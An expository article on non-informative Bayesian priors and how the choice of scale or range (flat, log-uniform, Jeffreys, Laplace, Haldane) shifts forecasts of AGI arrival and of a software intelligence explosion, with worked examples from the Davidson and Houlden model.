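# Non-informative priors in forecasts of AI progress, and whether they are neutral

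## What a prior is and why forecasts of AI progress need one

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability distribution that an analyst assigns to an unknown quantity before using the data. A non-informative prior is one that the analyst chooses by a general rule, hoping to add no opinion of their own. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often use such priors because their models depend on quantities that nobody can yet measure. One such quantity is the chance that a given year of research produces artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost.

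Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND. Prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, while some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, but people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, also disagreed widely about timelines. If two people agree on the data and on how the data bear on the question, and both reason by Bayes' rule, any disagreement between them must come from their priors.

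### Bayes' rule on a small example

Suppose a forecaster scores AI systems on a capability index that rises by g points a year. (All the numbers here are invented.) The growth rate g is a parameter, a fixed quantity in the model whose value the forecaster does not know. To keep the arithmetic short, let g be 5, 10 or 20, with a prior probability of one third each.

A year passes and the index goes up by 12 points. Measured rises scatter around the true rate with a normal, bell-shaped error whose standard deviation is 5 points. A rise of 12 is therefore fairly likely if g is 10 and less likely if g is 5 or 20. The probability of the observed data under each value of the parameter is the likelihood, and Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior:

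P(g | data) = P(data | g) × P(g) / P(data)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution after the update. P(data) only rescales the results so that they add up to one. The likelihoods of the three growth rates are in the ratio 0.38 to 0.92 to 0.28, so the posterior probabilities are about 24%, 59% and 18%.

If AGI is 60 points above today's score, growth of 5, 10 or 20 points a year reaches it in 12, 6 or 3 years, so the original prior gave a one-third chance of AGI in three years. The distribution over arrival times that follows from a prior is its implied forecast. After the update, the three-year chance is 18%. A more sceptical colleague, who started with 60%, 30% and 10% on the three growth rates, ends with a three-year chance of 5% after seeing the same data.

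More data would bring their probabilities closer. If the index had ten years of history with an average rise of 12 points, both would assign more than 99.9% probability to g = 10, the nearest of the three candidates.

They could still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Suppose that AI systems take over the research once the index has risen another 30 points, and that growth then changes by a factor k. The data from ten years of human-led research are equally likely whatever k is, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior on k unchanged. If g is 10, AGI is nine years away when k is one half and less than four years away when k is 4.

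### When data overwhelm a prior and when they cannot

Under suitable conditions, the influence of the prior fades faster than the random error in the data as observations accumulate. This result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, is the usual reassurance about priors, but the conditions matter a good deal. *The Prior Can Generally Only Be Understood in the Context of the Likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) gives the example of 75 trials. If 40 succeed, almost any sensible prior gives much the same answer, and two standard defaults, the flat prior and Jeffreys's prior, both put the chance of success on the next trial at 53%. If all 75 succeed, the flat prior puts the chance of a first failure on the next trial at 1.3%, about twice the 0.7% from Jeffreys's prior.

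A flat prior can mislead even when the sample is large. Gelman and colleagues reanalysed a survey of about 3,000 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With a flat prior on the true difference, there is a 99.2% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But known differences in the human sex ratio between groups are mostly around half a point or less. A prior that allows for a difference of half a point to a point reduces the estimate to 0.2 points, give or take 0.5. The flat prior was in effect a strong claim that large differences are plausible.

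Among the parameters of AI forecasts, the growth of computing power is the one estimated mainly from data, because researchers have many measurements of it. Sarma and colleagues count it among the inputs with real predictive value, along with capital investment and scaling laws, the regular relations between the resources used to train a model and its performance. Recent trends in capability, such as the length of task that AI systems can complete, are in roughly the same position. But the data fix the growth rate only over the years observed, and a forecast of whether the trend will change next year depends more on the prior.

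The yearly chance of AGI is at the other extreme. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, treats each year since 1956, when the field began with a conference at Dartmouth, as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. Every trial has failed, and the model uses no other record of progress. Sixty-odd failures are strong evidence against a high yearly chance but do little to distinguish between low ones. In the version of the model that Davidson favours, 64 failures lower an initial estimate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 164, and an initial estimate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,064. The first estimate was ten times the second before the failures and is still more than six times the second after them. Davidson concludes that, in this framework, a probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% would mainly reflect a view, formed before AI research began, of how difficult AGI is.

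Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI had come to AGI, and AI has advanced a great deal since. A forecaster today would surely want to include that evidence. But doing so requires a model of how present capabilities lead to AGI, and such a model has unmeasured parameters of its own.

Two of them concern what happens after AI systems take over AI research. One is the returns to software research, r, which determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down. Past research offers some guidance, but humans did most of it. The evidence may improve if laboratories track how much AI is already speeding up AI research, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. They call this the indicator most relevant to rapid gains. The other is the ceiling on software efficiency, or how much more capability better software could get from the same hardware. It limits the size of a software intelligence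 explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without extra hardware.

There is hardly anything to observe about the ceiling. The estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* come from asking various people to guess how far efficiency could go beyond that of the human brain, then having others review the results. In a later comment, its author called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed it was fair to say that the range should be much wider, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. Oddly, then, a forecaster who admits to knowing less about the ceiling ends up with a more alarming forecast.

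Frequentist statistics, the main rival to Bayesian statistics, does without a prior, but this has drawbacks. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) works through a physics experiment in which nine background events are expected in a year and only five are recorded. The standard frequentist method gives a 90% upper limit on the signal of 0.27 events per kilogram per year, while a Bayesian calculation with a flat prior gives 3.88. With a second, more typical year of data, the frequentist limit loosens to 1.06, while the Bayesian one tightens to about 2.9. The frequentist 90% describes how often the method would succeed over many imagined repetitions of the experiment. Someone who has to plan for AGI wants a probability for the one case at hand, which requires a prior.

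### Proper and improper priors

A prior is proper if its total probability is one. Some popular rules produce priors that don't meet this condition. For example, a prior that spreads probability evenly over all positive numbers has an infinite total, however thinly the probability is spread. Statisticians call such priors improper, but accept them because updating on data often yields a proper posterior anyway.

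An improper prior does not always give a proper posterior. The Haldane prior for an unknown chance p, proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), is improper because the area under it is infinite near 0 and near 1. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008) point out in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* that its posterior is undefined when every trial has had the same outcome. A record of only failed attempts at AGI is such a case.

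If the forecaster fixes this by limiting the prior's range, the forecast depends on the limit. For the factor k from the small example, a flat prior between 0 and 2 gives a 50% chance that growth speeds up when AI takes over the research (k above 1). With an upper limit of 10 the chance is 90%, and with a limit of 100 it is 99%. The data don't help the forecaster choose the limit, so the choice reflects the forecaster's opinion, even though it looks like a technical detail.

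Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, found the same problem in ordinary statistical models with little data. Replacing an improper prior with a very wide proper one made the posterior formally valid, but the resulting interval depended heavily on the prior's width and did not stabilize over any range of widths. The statistician José Bernardo writes in *Reference Analysis* that simple proper flat priors often hide assumptions that can dominate an analysis or even invalidate it.

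### The search for a prior without opinions

In 1763 Thomas Bayes, and later Pierre-Simon Laplace, gave equal prior probability to every value of an unknown chance. Laplace justified this by what became known as the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. According to *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (Berger, 2004), this approach was central to statistics for most of the nineteenth century.

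The weakness of assigning equal probabilities is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Kass and Wasserman repeat an example about life around the star Sirius. If the two possibilities are life and no life, the probability of life is one half. If "no life" is split into planets without life and no planets, the probability of life drops to one third, though nobody has learned anything about Sirius.

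Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, did most to rescue the idea. In 1931 he held that a given body of data justifies exactly one probability for any proposition. In 1946 he published a general rule for constructing priors that give equivalent results on any scale of the parameter. His philosophy was softening by then, and Kass and Wasserman trace how he came to see the choice of prior as a convention that scientists might settle by international agreement, as they had settled units of measurement. Jeffreys replied "but who needs a definition?" when the statistician L. J. Savage remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" precisely.

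Others kept looking for a principle. From 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes developed the maximum-entropy method, which picks the most uncertain distribution consistent with what the analyst knows. Bernardo proposed reference priors in 1979, and *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) gave them a rigorous general definition. Roughly, a reference prior is the one that lets an analyst expect to learn the most from the data. Analysts who use more recent "weakly informative" priors don't claim ignorance, and use general knowledge to give implausible values less weight.

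Few people who build noninformative priors still say that these priors represent ignorance. *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* (2014) quotes Bernardo and Adrian Smith as writing that "there is no 'objective' prior that represents ignorance". When Irony and Singpurwalla asked Bernardo whether the users of such priors were honest Bayesians, he replied that they were not dishonest, but too often did not know quite what their priors implied.

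The case for default priors is practical, and it is strong where data exist. Berger describes a problem in medical diagnosis with three unknown rates and only 20 observations of each. In a simulation, 95% intervals from Jeffreys priors missed the true answer between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time, very close to the ideal of 5% and better than the classical methods Berger compared them with. But for small samples, Kass and Wasserman thought it "dangerous to put faith in any 'default' solution", and a forecaster of AGI lacks even 20 direct observations, with no successes to count and no fully automated research to observe.

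### What "neutral" could mean

A forecaster who calls a prior neutral may mean that it gives equal weight to all values of the parameter. For example, if growth speeds up when a parameter k is above 1, a flat prior on k between 0.5 and 4 implies an 86% probability that growth speeds up, simply because 86% of that range is above 1.

Neutrality could also mean getting the same answer whatever scale the forecaster uses, and the flat prior fails that test. With g at 10, the same range of k means that the last 30 points take between nine months and six years. A flat prior on that time, instead of on k, covers the same cases but puts the probability of speeding up at 43%. A log-uniform prior, which gives each doubling equal probability, puts it at 67% whether the scale is k or time.

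A planner, however, probably takes "neutral" to mean that the prior does not favor any outcome that matters for the plan. The log-uniform prior meets this standard only by luck. If we widen its range to run from one quarter to 4, the probability of speeding up becomes 50%, but the probability of AGI within four years is then only 10%. Because a prior that gives even odds on one outcome usually gives uneven odds on others, anyone who calls a prior neutral in this sense has to say which outcome they mean.

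Early arrival of AGI is a concern for safety planning because it would leave less time to build safeguards and institutions. A software intelligence explosion is another, because control measures that work on one generation of systems may soon face a much stronger one. The third concern is little warning time, which can accompany a late arrival as well as an early one. Sarma and colleagues caution that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. In the small example with k at 4, the last 30 points take nine months, so a government that reviewed AI once a year could miss that whole period.

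## Choosing the scale on which a prior is flat

In the small example with the growth factor k, a flat prior on k gave an 86% chance that growth speeds up, and a flat prior on the time taken gave 43%. Anyone who spreads probability evenly over a continuous quantity faces this dependence on scale. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which the economist John Maynard Keynes renamed the principle of indifference in 1921, is clear enough for six separate candidates but incomplete for a range of values, because the forecaster must first decide which intervals count as equal.

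The formula for changing variables shows why. Suppose θ is a parameter with prior density p(θ), and φ is another quantity that corresponds to it one-to-one, such as its reciprocal. The density of φ is then

q(φ) = p(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

The last factor, |dθ/dφ|, measures how much the change of scale stretches or squeezes each small interval. It is constant for a conversion such as miles to kilometres, so a flat prior stays flat. It varies when the change is nonlinear. If φ = 1/θ, the factor is 1/φ², so a prior that is flat in θ concentrates its probability on small values of φ.

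The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the problem with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. Equal weight on lengths gives a probability of one half that the next cube has a side of 1 centimetre or less. The faces have areas of up to 4 square centimetres, and equal weight on areas gives the same event a probability of one quarter, while equal weight on volumes gives it one eighth.

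Joseph Bertrand had published a similar puzzle in 1889, about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. If the chord's endpoints are uniform around the circle, the chance is one third. If its distance from the centre is uniform, the chance is one half, and if its midpoint is uniform over the disc, the chance is one quarter. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed.

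### When symmetry can settle the scale

Edwin Jaynes replied in 1973 that Bertrand's puzzle does not specify the circle's size, position or orientation, so two people who differ only on those points face the same problem and should give the same answer. He found that only one distribution of chords stays the same under changes to all three. It makes the chord's distance from the centre uniform, so the answer is one half. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a circle drawn on the floor, and the results of 128 tosses fitted the prediction closely.

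The same reasoning leads to the log-uniform prior. Suppose a prior must be set on a length θ without knowing the unit of measurement. Converting inches to centimetres multiplies every value by 2.54, and the prior should keep the same form afterwards. Only a density proportional to a power of θ does this, and only 1/θ also keeps the probabilities the same. That density is flat in the logarithm of θ. It also gives consistent probabilities in the cube factory whether the cubes are described by side, area or volume, because squaring or cubing a number doubles or triples its logarithm.

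Symmetry determines the shape of the prior but not its limits. The area under 1/θ is infinite near zero, and van Fraassen's factory has no smallest cube, so we have to choose a minimum side. If the minimum is half a centimetre, the chance of a side of 1 centimetre or less is 50%. If it is a tenth of a centimetre, the chance is 77%.

Jaynes's method works when a forecaster can list the changes that make no difference, which requires some knowledge of how the outcome is produced. For example, someone who tosses straws while standing cannot aim at a particular part of a small circle, so the circle's exact position makes no difference. If they instead draw chords by spinning a pointer twice to mark two points on the rim, the right answer is one third.

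Parameters in AI forecasts rarely have so much symmetry. A yearly rate has a unit, so switching from years to months should not change the result. But the returns to software research, r, is a pure number, and progress slows down when r is below 1 and speeds up when it is above 1. A symmetry argument that treats all multiples of r alike leaves out this threshold, which is what makes r interesting. Jeffreys's rule gives equivalent results on every scale, but it requires a statistical model of the data.

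### How the Forethought model works

Davidson and Houlden use r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025. Their simulation starts when AI can do all of a laboratory's AI research. For illustration, they suppose that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher. The amount of computing hardware stays constant throughout the simulation, so all further gains come from software, which includes data as well as algorithms.

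Let S be the level of software, L the cognitive labour that goes into research, and C the computing power available for experiments. Leaving out constants, the model's law of motion is

growth rate of S = (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to computing power, λ accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Once AI does the research, labour is proportional to S, because better software amounts to more AI researchers on the same hardware. Replacing L with S and holding C constant makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λα−β).

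Davidson and Houlden write p for λα and r for λα/β. The time that software takes to double then follows a simple rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

When r is above 1, the exponent is negative, so each doubling is quicker than the one before. With p at its median of 0.3, each doubling takes 37% longer than the last if r is 0.4, about 3% less time if r is 1.2, and 14% less if r is 3.6.

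Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the pair takes three months and progress slows. If it needs only three, they take six weeks and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

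A constant r above 1 would send software to infinity in a finite time, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling. Each time software doubles, they subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating once r falls to 1, so acceleration lasts for a fraction 1 − 1/r of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, where r is the starting value. That fraction is one sixth if r starts at 1.2 and 72% if it starts at 3.6.

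The simulation repeatedly draws its inputs at random. Three of them have log-uniform priors: r between 0.4 and 3.6, p between 0.15 and 0.6, and the initial speed-up of software progress between 2 and 32 times. The distance to the ceiling has a flat prior between 6 and 16 years of progress at recent rates. In 57% of the runs, software improvements alone produce at least three years of AI progress in one year, and in 18% they produce at least ten. The figures for the same amounts of progress in four months or less are 41% and 12%.

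These are years of overall progress at the recent pace, and Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of that pace. Three years of overall progress in one year therefore means six years' worth of software gains. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, recommend taking at most one significant figure seriously, and warn of "garbage in, garbage out". The model keeps hardware constant, which probably makes the simulated explosion too small. But weaker AI systems may already have found many of the easy improvements before the simulation starts, which would make the simulated explosion too large.

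### One range, three probabilities

Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%. This follows directly from their prior on r, because on a logarithmic scale the part of the range above 1 is ln 3.6 / ln 9 of the whole, or 58%.

The chance of acceleration depends on the scale on which the prior is flat, even if the range stays the same. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. A prior that is flat in r from 0.4 to 3.6 gives acceleration a probability of 81%, because 2.6 of the range's length of 3.2 lies above 1. On the scale of 1/r, the same range runs from 0.28 to 2.5, and progress accelerates if 1/r is below 1. A prior that is flat in 1/r therefore gives acceleration a probability of about 33%.

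| Prior on r between 0.4 and 3.6 | Median r | Progress accelerates (r above 1) | Accelerates for at least half the way to the ceiling (r above 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in r | 2.0 | 81% | 50% |
| Log-uniform | 1.2 | 58% | 27% |
| Flat in 1/r | 0.72 | 33% | 10% |

The gap is proportionally wider for the more dramatic outcome, a long acceleration, which is five times as likely under the first prior as under the last.

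There are good reasons to choose 1/r as the scale on which the prior is flat. The rule for doubling times contains 1/r, not r, and 1/r is the number of times that cumulative research effort must double to double software once. Also, β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, equals p/r, so a forecaster who fixed p and put a flat prior on β would have a flat prior on 1/r. Economists often report their results as β rather than r. For example, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, cite a well-known estimate for the whole US economy that puts β at about 3.1 when λ is 1, and convert it to an r of 0.32.

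Davidson and Houlden consider a related objection in an appendix, that they should have sampled β and λα, which are the more fundamental quantities. They reply that the best evidence bears on r itself, since r is the growth of research output divided by the growth of research input. This is a good reason to draw r independently of p, but it does not help with the choice of scale, because dividing input growth by output growth uses the same evidence and gives 1/r.

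The initial speed-up raises the same problem. For a speed-up between 2 and 32 times, a log-uniform prior has a median of 8 and a flat prior has a median of 17. One could also put a flat prior on the doubling time of software after the speed-up. Davidson and Houlden put the doubling time at three months before the speed-up, so it would be between three days and six and a half weeks afterwards. A flat prior over that range gives a median speed-up of 3.8.

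Davidson and Houlden had several estimates of the speed-up. Five AI researchers gave survey answers that implied a speed-up of 10 times when asked about the total, and 28 times when asked about separate sources of speed-up. An estimate based on other interviews gave 21, and a simple economic model gave 15. One analysis gave only 5, for a system that may be about as capable as the one they had in mind. They chose to "err conservative", partly because earlier systems may already have made the easiest improvements. A median of 17 would have been closer to most of their estimates than 8 is. The log scale therefore involves a substantive judgement, and "conservative" here means a smaller explosion, which is not what a safety planner would normally mean by the word.

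### Where the range for r came from

Davidson and Houlden worked out the median of their prior on r step by step, starting with evidence from computer vision, and then used a standard shape for the distribution by default. Erdil and colleagues had compared the growth in training efficiency in computer vision between 2012 and 2022 with the growth in the number of researchers. The comparison gave a median estimate of 1.4, meaning that efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time research effort doubled.

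Davidson and Houlden doubled this figure because more efficient training also yields more capable systems, then raised it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments will no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have ever larger hardware on which to find new algorithms. They then subtracted 0.5, assuming that returns will have worsened by 2030. This left 1.2, and they set the ends of the range at a third of that and three times that.

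Small changes in this chain matter. In an earlier comment with the same steps, Davidson first calculated the last reduction as 1.02, then cut it to "perhaps ~0.5" to allow for improvements after training. The published paper instead gets 0.51 by counting three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, where the comment had counted six. Three fits the pace quoted in both places. With a reduction of 1.02, the median would have been about 0.7, and a log-uniform prior of the same width would have put the chance of acceleration at 32%.

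The starting point also depends on a prior. Erdil and colleagues had only one number for efficiency growth in computer vision, so they needed priors on λ and β. They used a half-Cauchy, a long-tailed distribution, for both. The reciprocal of a half-Cauchy variable with unit scale has the same distribution, so their prior on r has a median of 1 and gives acceleration a 50% chance whether one works with r or 1/r. The prior is also wide, with 90% of its probability between 0.027 and 37.5. After the update, the 90% interval for r in computer vision was 0.82 to 2.42.

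A single data point narrowed the estimate a lot, and Erdil and colleagues were wary of this. The model also needed a reference time scale, and they found that their choices of scale were "not as benign as one might hope". When progress is slow relative to that scale, the update tends to favour diminishing returns as the explanation, and therefore a low r. They warn that, with so little data, the estimates remain sensitive to exactly how one specifies the priors.

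Estimates for other fields vary widely. From the same study, Eth and Davidson collect central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Their own rough calculation for algorithms in general gives about 4. After allowing for gains in capability, they suggest a best guess between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

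Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, added language models and found a central estimate of r above 1 there too. But they distrust the data, because counts of published papers miss ideas that spill over from neighbouring fields, and the output measure is an average growth rate instead of a time series. When they measured research input by OpenAI's staff and computing power, they got an r just under 1.

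Ho and Whitfill's most important point is that r should be lower if labour grows while computing power stands still. In a laboratory that spends two thirds of its research budget on computing, labour accounts for only a third of research input, so they argue that all their estimates of r should fall by a factor of three, which puts every one below 1. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction for this, from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three instead and applied their later reductions in the same proportions, a log-uniform prior of the same width would have a median of about 0.5 and give a 21% chance of acceleration.

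In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields, as preliminary evidence that an explosion is possible. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They treat computing power as a separate bottleneck on which the evidence is mixed. Because these are the same estimates that Ho and Whitfill would divide by three, the two papers are not independent evidence for a high r.

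*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) splits the condition for acceleration into three factors whose product must exceed 1: the return to research, the effect of AI capabilities on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capabilities. There is almost no evidence about the second factor. To meet the paper's threshold, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, must raise research effort by about 15%. A rough calculation from the last two years of progress puts the current gain below that. But humans were still doing much of the research in those years, so the result does not rule out acceleration after full automation.

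### The complaint about false precision

When Davidson and Houlden's paper came out, some readers objected that its model was too elaborate for its evidence. One asked why a learning algorithm better than the brain's should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for knowledge. Davidson answered that the core of the model is four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. An explicit simulation also lets readers see what the assumptions imply and substitute their own. But Davidson accepted part of the criticism and added warnings, and the paper's opening now describes the results as "significantly influenced by guesswork and subjective judgement".

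Davidson is right about transparency, because nobody could have recalculated the chance of acceleration on another scale if the paper had offered only a verbal opinion. The critics also have a point, and the choice of scale strengthens it, because a reader who sees 57%, even with advice to round it, is unlikely to guess that an equally simple prior on the same range could raise or lower the chance of acceleration by about 25 percentage points.

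### What speaks for each scale

A flat prior on r has some justification. Since r counts doublings of software, it is already a logarithmic measure of progress, and equal steps in r correspond to equal multiples of software. The ceiling in the model also works by subtracting equal amounts from r. But a flat prior on a linear scale can be badly misleading when a quantity spans many orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden's ceiling lies between 10^6 and 10^16 times the initial efficiency. A flat prior on that multiple would put 90% of the probability in the last of the ten orders of magnitude. They instead made the prior flat in years of progress, at one order of magnitude a year, which is in effect a log-uniform prior on efficiency.

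The inverse scale suits someone who thinks mainly about how hard the next improvement will be. It makes the rate of acceleration easy to reason about because, for a given p, the exponent in the doubling-time rule changes linearly with 1/r. Its weakness is that it puts a lot of probability on low values of r. If r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, a prior that is flat in 1/r puts more than half of the probability below 0.75, although most published estimates for AI software, before any correction for computing power, are above 1.

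The log scale probably has the strongest case for r. Davidson and Houlden built up their median mostly by multiplying uncertain factors, and errors in factors add up on a log scale. Erdil and colleagues' interval for computer vision is also close to symmetric in logarithms, with each end a factor of about 1.7 from the median. And a log-uniform prior gives the same answer whether it is placed on r or 1/r. The prior is still not neutral about whether an explosion happens, because its 58% probability of one comes from the median of 1.2 and the width of the range.

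The width of the range deserves as much attention as the scale. The table below keeps 1.2 as the midpoint on the log scale and changes only the width.

| Range for r | Flat in r | Log-uniform | Flat in 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.8 (a factor of 1.5 each way) | 80% | 72% | 64% |
| 0.4 to 3.6 (a factor of 3) | 81% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.12 to 12 (a factor of 10) | 93% | 54% | 11% |

With a narrow range, the choice of scale makes a modest difference, and better measurements of r would do more to settle the question than any argument about principles. As the range widens, a flat prior on r pushes the probability of an explosion towards 1, and a flat prior on 1/r pushes it towards 0. Widening the range of r out of modesty therefore makes an explosion look more certain, as it does with the flat prior on k. The log-uniform prior moves towards 50%, but only because the range extends by equal factors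 above and below a point near 1.

Moving only one end of the range can matter just as much. If the lower end were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the log-uniform chance of acceleration would fall from 58% to 44%. If a forecaster took Eth and Davidson's best guess of 1 to 4 as the whole range, acceleration would be certain on every scale. Davidson and Houlden explain at length how they reached a median of 1.2, but they give no derivation for the factor of three on either side, which matters about as much.

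## Jeffreys and other rule-based priors for the yearly chance of AGI

Davidson and Houlden could centre their prior for r on measurements from computer vision and other fields. Forecasters have no similar measurements for the yearly chance of AGI, because every year of research so far has ended without it. They have therefore used formal rules that produce a prior from only a description of the problem. Three of the best-known rules, applied to the same record of years without AGI, give chances of zero, 11% and 20% for AGI within the same 16 years.

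Here, p is the chance that a year of research produces AGI if earlier years have not. It is unrelated to the exponent p in Davidson and Houlden's model. The rules treat p as unknown but the same every year. This assumption is unrealistic, but Davidson argues, not quite conclusively, that better models would change the forecast by less than a factor of two.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer starts from a flat prior on the unknown chance, and it works equally well for a run of failures. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. With a flat prior the posterior is proportional to the same expression, and dividing by the area under the curve, 1/(n + 1), makes it a proper distribution. The chance of success next year is the average of p over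 this posterior:

P(success next year) = ∫ p (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

Each further failure raises n by one. To get the chance of m more failures, we multiply the yearly chances of failure, and nearly all the terms cancel:

P(m more failures) = (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Davidson applied this to the 64 years between the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and the end of 2020. The chance of AGI in 2021 is then 1 in 66. The chance of another 16 years without AGI is 65/81, or 80%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%. After n years without AGI, the formula also gives an even chance of another n + 1 years without it, so the median arrival date is 2085.

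### Jeffreys's rule

Jeffreys's rule starts from the Fisher information, which measures how well the data can be expected to separate neighbouring values of a parameter. If L is the likelihood, the Fisher information is the average, over the data that might occur, of how sharply log L curves:

I(p) = average of −d²(log L)/dp²

For a single year, log L is log p if AGI arrives and log(1 − p) if it does not. The curvatures are 1/p² and 1/(1 − p)², and the two outcomes have probabilities p and 1 − p, so

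I(p) = p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/(p(1 − p))

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, p^(−1/2)(1 − p)^(−1/2). The rule uses the square root because changing the scale from p to φ multiplies the Fisher information by (dp/dφ)², and so multiplies its square root by |dp/dφ|, which is the factor in the formula for changing variables. Two forecasters who apply the rule on different scales therefore get the same prior.

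The Jeffreys prior is U-shaped, with more weight near 0 and near 1 than a flat prior has. It puts 6.4% of the probability on yearly chances below 1 in 100, where the flat prior puts 1%. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives a reason for extra weight near zero: a flat prior makes a chance between 0 and 0.0001 no more probable than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed.

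After n failures, the Jeffreys prior gives a chance of 1/(2n + 2) for the next year, or 1 in 130 after 64 failures. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 10.5%, which Davidson rounds to 11%. Using the Jeffreys prior instead of Laplace's rule has a larger effect on the median. Laplace's rule gives even odds of AGI within 65 years of 2020, and the Jeffreys prior gives even odds within about 193 years.

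### Virtual successes and the first-trial probability

Both priors belong to the beta family, whose densities are proportional to p^(v−1)(1 − p)^(w−1). When a beta prior is updated, each success adds one to v and each failure adds one to w, so starting with the prior is like having already seen v successes and w failures before the first real trial. Laplace's prior has one of each. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains these imaginary trials as a way to express that success and failure are both possible.

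Davidson describes each beta prior by two numbers. The first-trial probability, v/(v + w), is the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures

P(success next year) = 1/(N + n/v)

The Haldane prior is the limit as v and w both shrink to zero, and it has no proper posterior after a run of failures. As v approaches zero, the estimate after even one failure also approaches zero. This limit is the observed frequency of success, which for AGI is 0 out of 64.

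All three priors have a first-trial probability of one half, at least in the limit, and differ only in the number of virtual successes. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains that each is flat on some scale, so a forecaster who picks one of these rules has in effect picked a scale.

| Prior | Scale on which it is flat | Virtual successes | Chance of AGI in 2021 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
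|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | p | 1 | 1 in 66 | 20% |
| Jeffreys | arcsin(2p − 1) | 0.5 | 1 in 130 | 11% |
| Haldane | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a forecaster makes the Haldane prior usable by ruling out yearly chances below 1 in 10,000, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 5%. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, it is about 2.5%.

Davidson's own priors keep the number of virtual successes between 0.5 and 1, the Jeffreys and Laplace values, but change the first-trial probability to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on historical comparisons. Davidson stays near one virtual success because this number affects how much the estimate falls after years without AGI. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 and 50 years pass without AGI. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1 in 150. With ten, it falls only to 1 in 105, and with a tenth of one, it falls to 1 in 600. Davidson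 finds the last update far too large, because 50 failures are not very surprising if the yearly chance is 1 in 100.

### What the rules implied in 1956

A first-trial probability of one half means that someone at the Dartmouth conference should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year. Laplace's rule gives a 91% chance of AGI by 1966, and the Jeffreys prior gives 82%. It was well known in 1956 that ambitious research projects usually take a long time, and anyone who knew this would have rejected both figures.

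These numbers also depend on the length of a trial. Nothing about AI research makes a year the natural length, and a forecaster who uses months instead gives even odds on success in the first month.

| Length of one trial | AGI within ten years of 1956, Laplace | AGI within ten years of 1956, Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 75% |
| One year | 91% | 82% |
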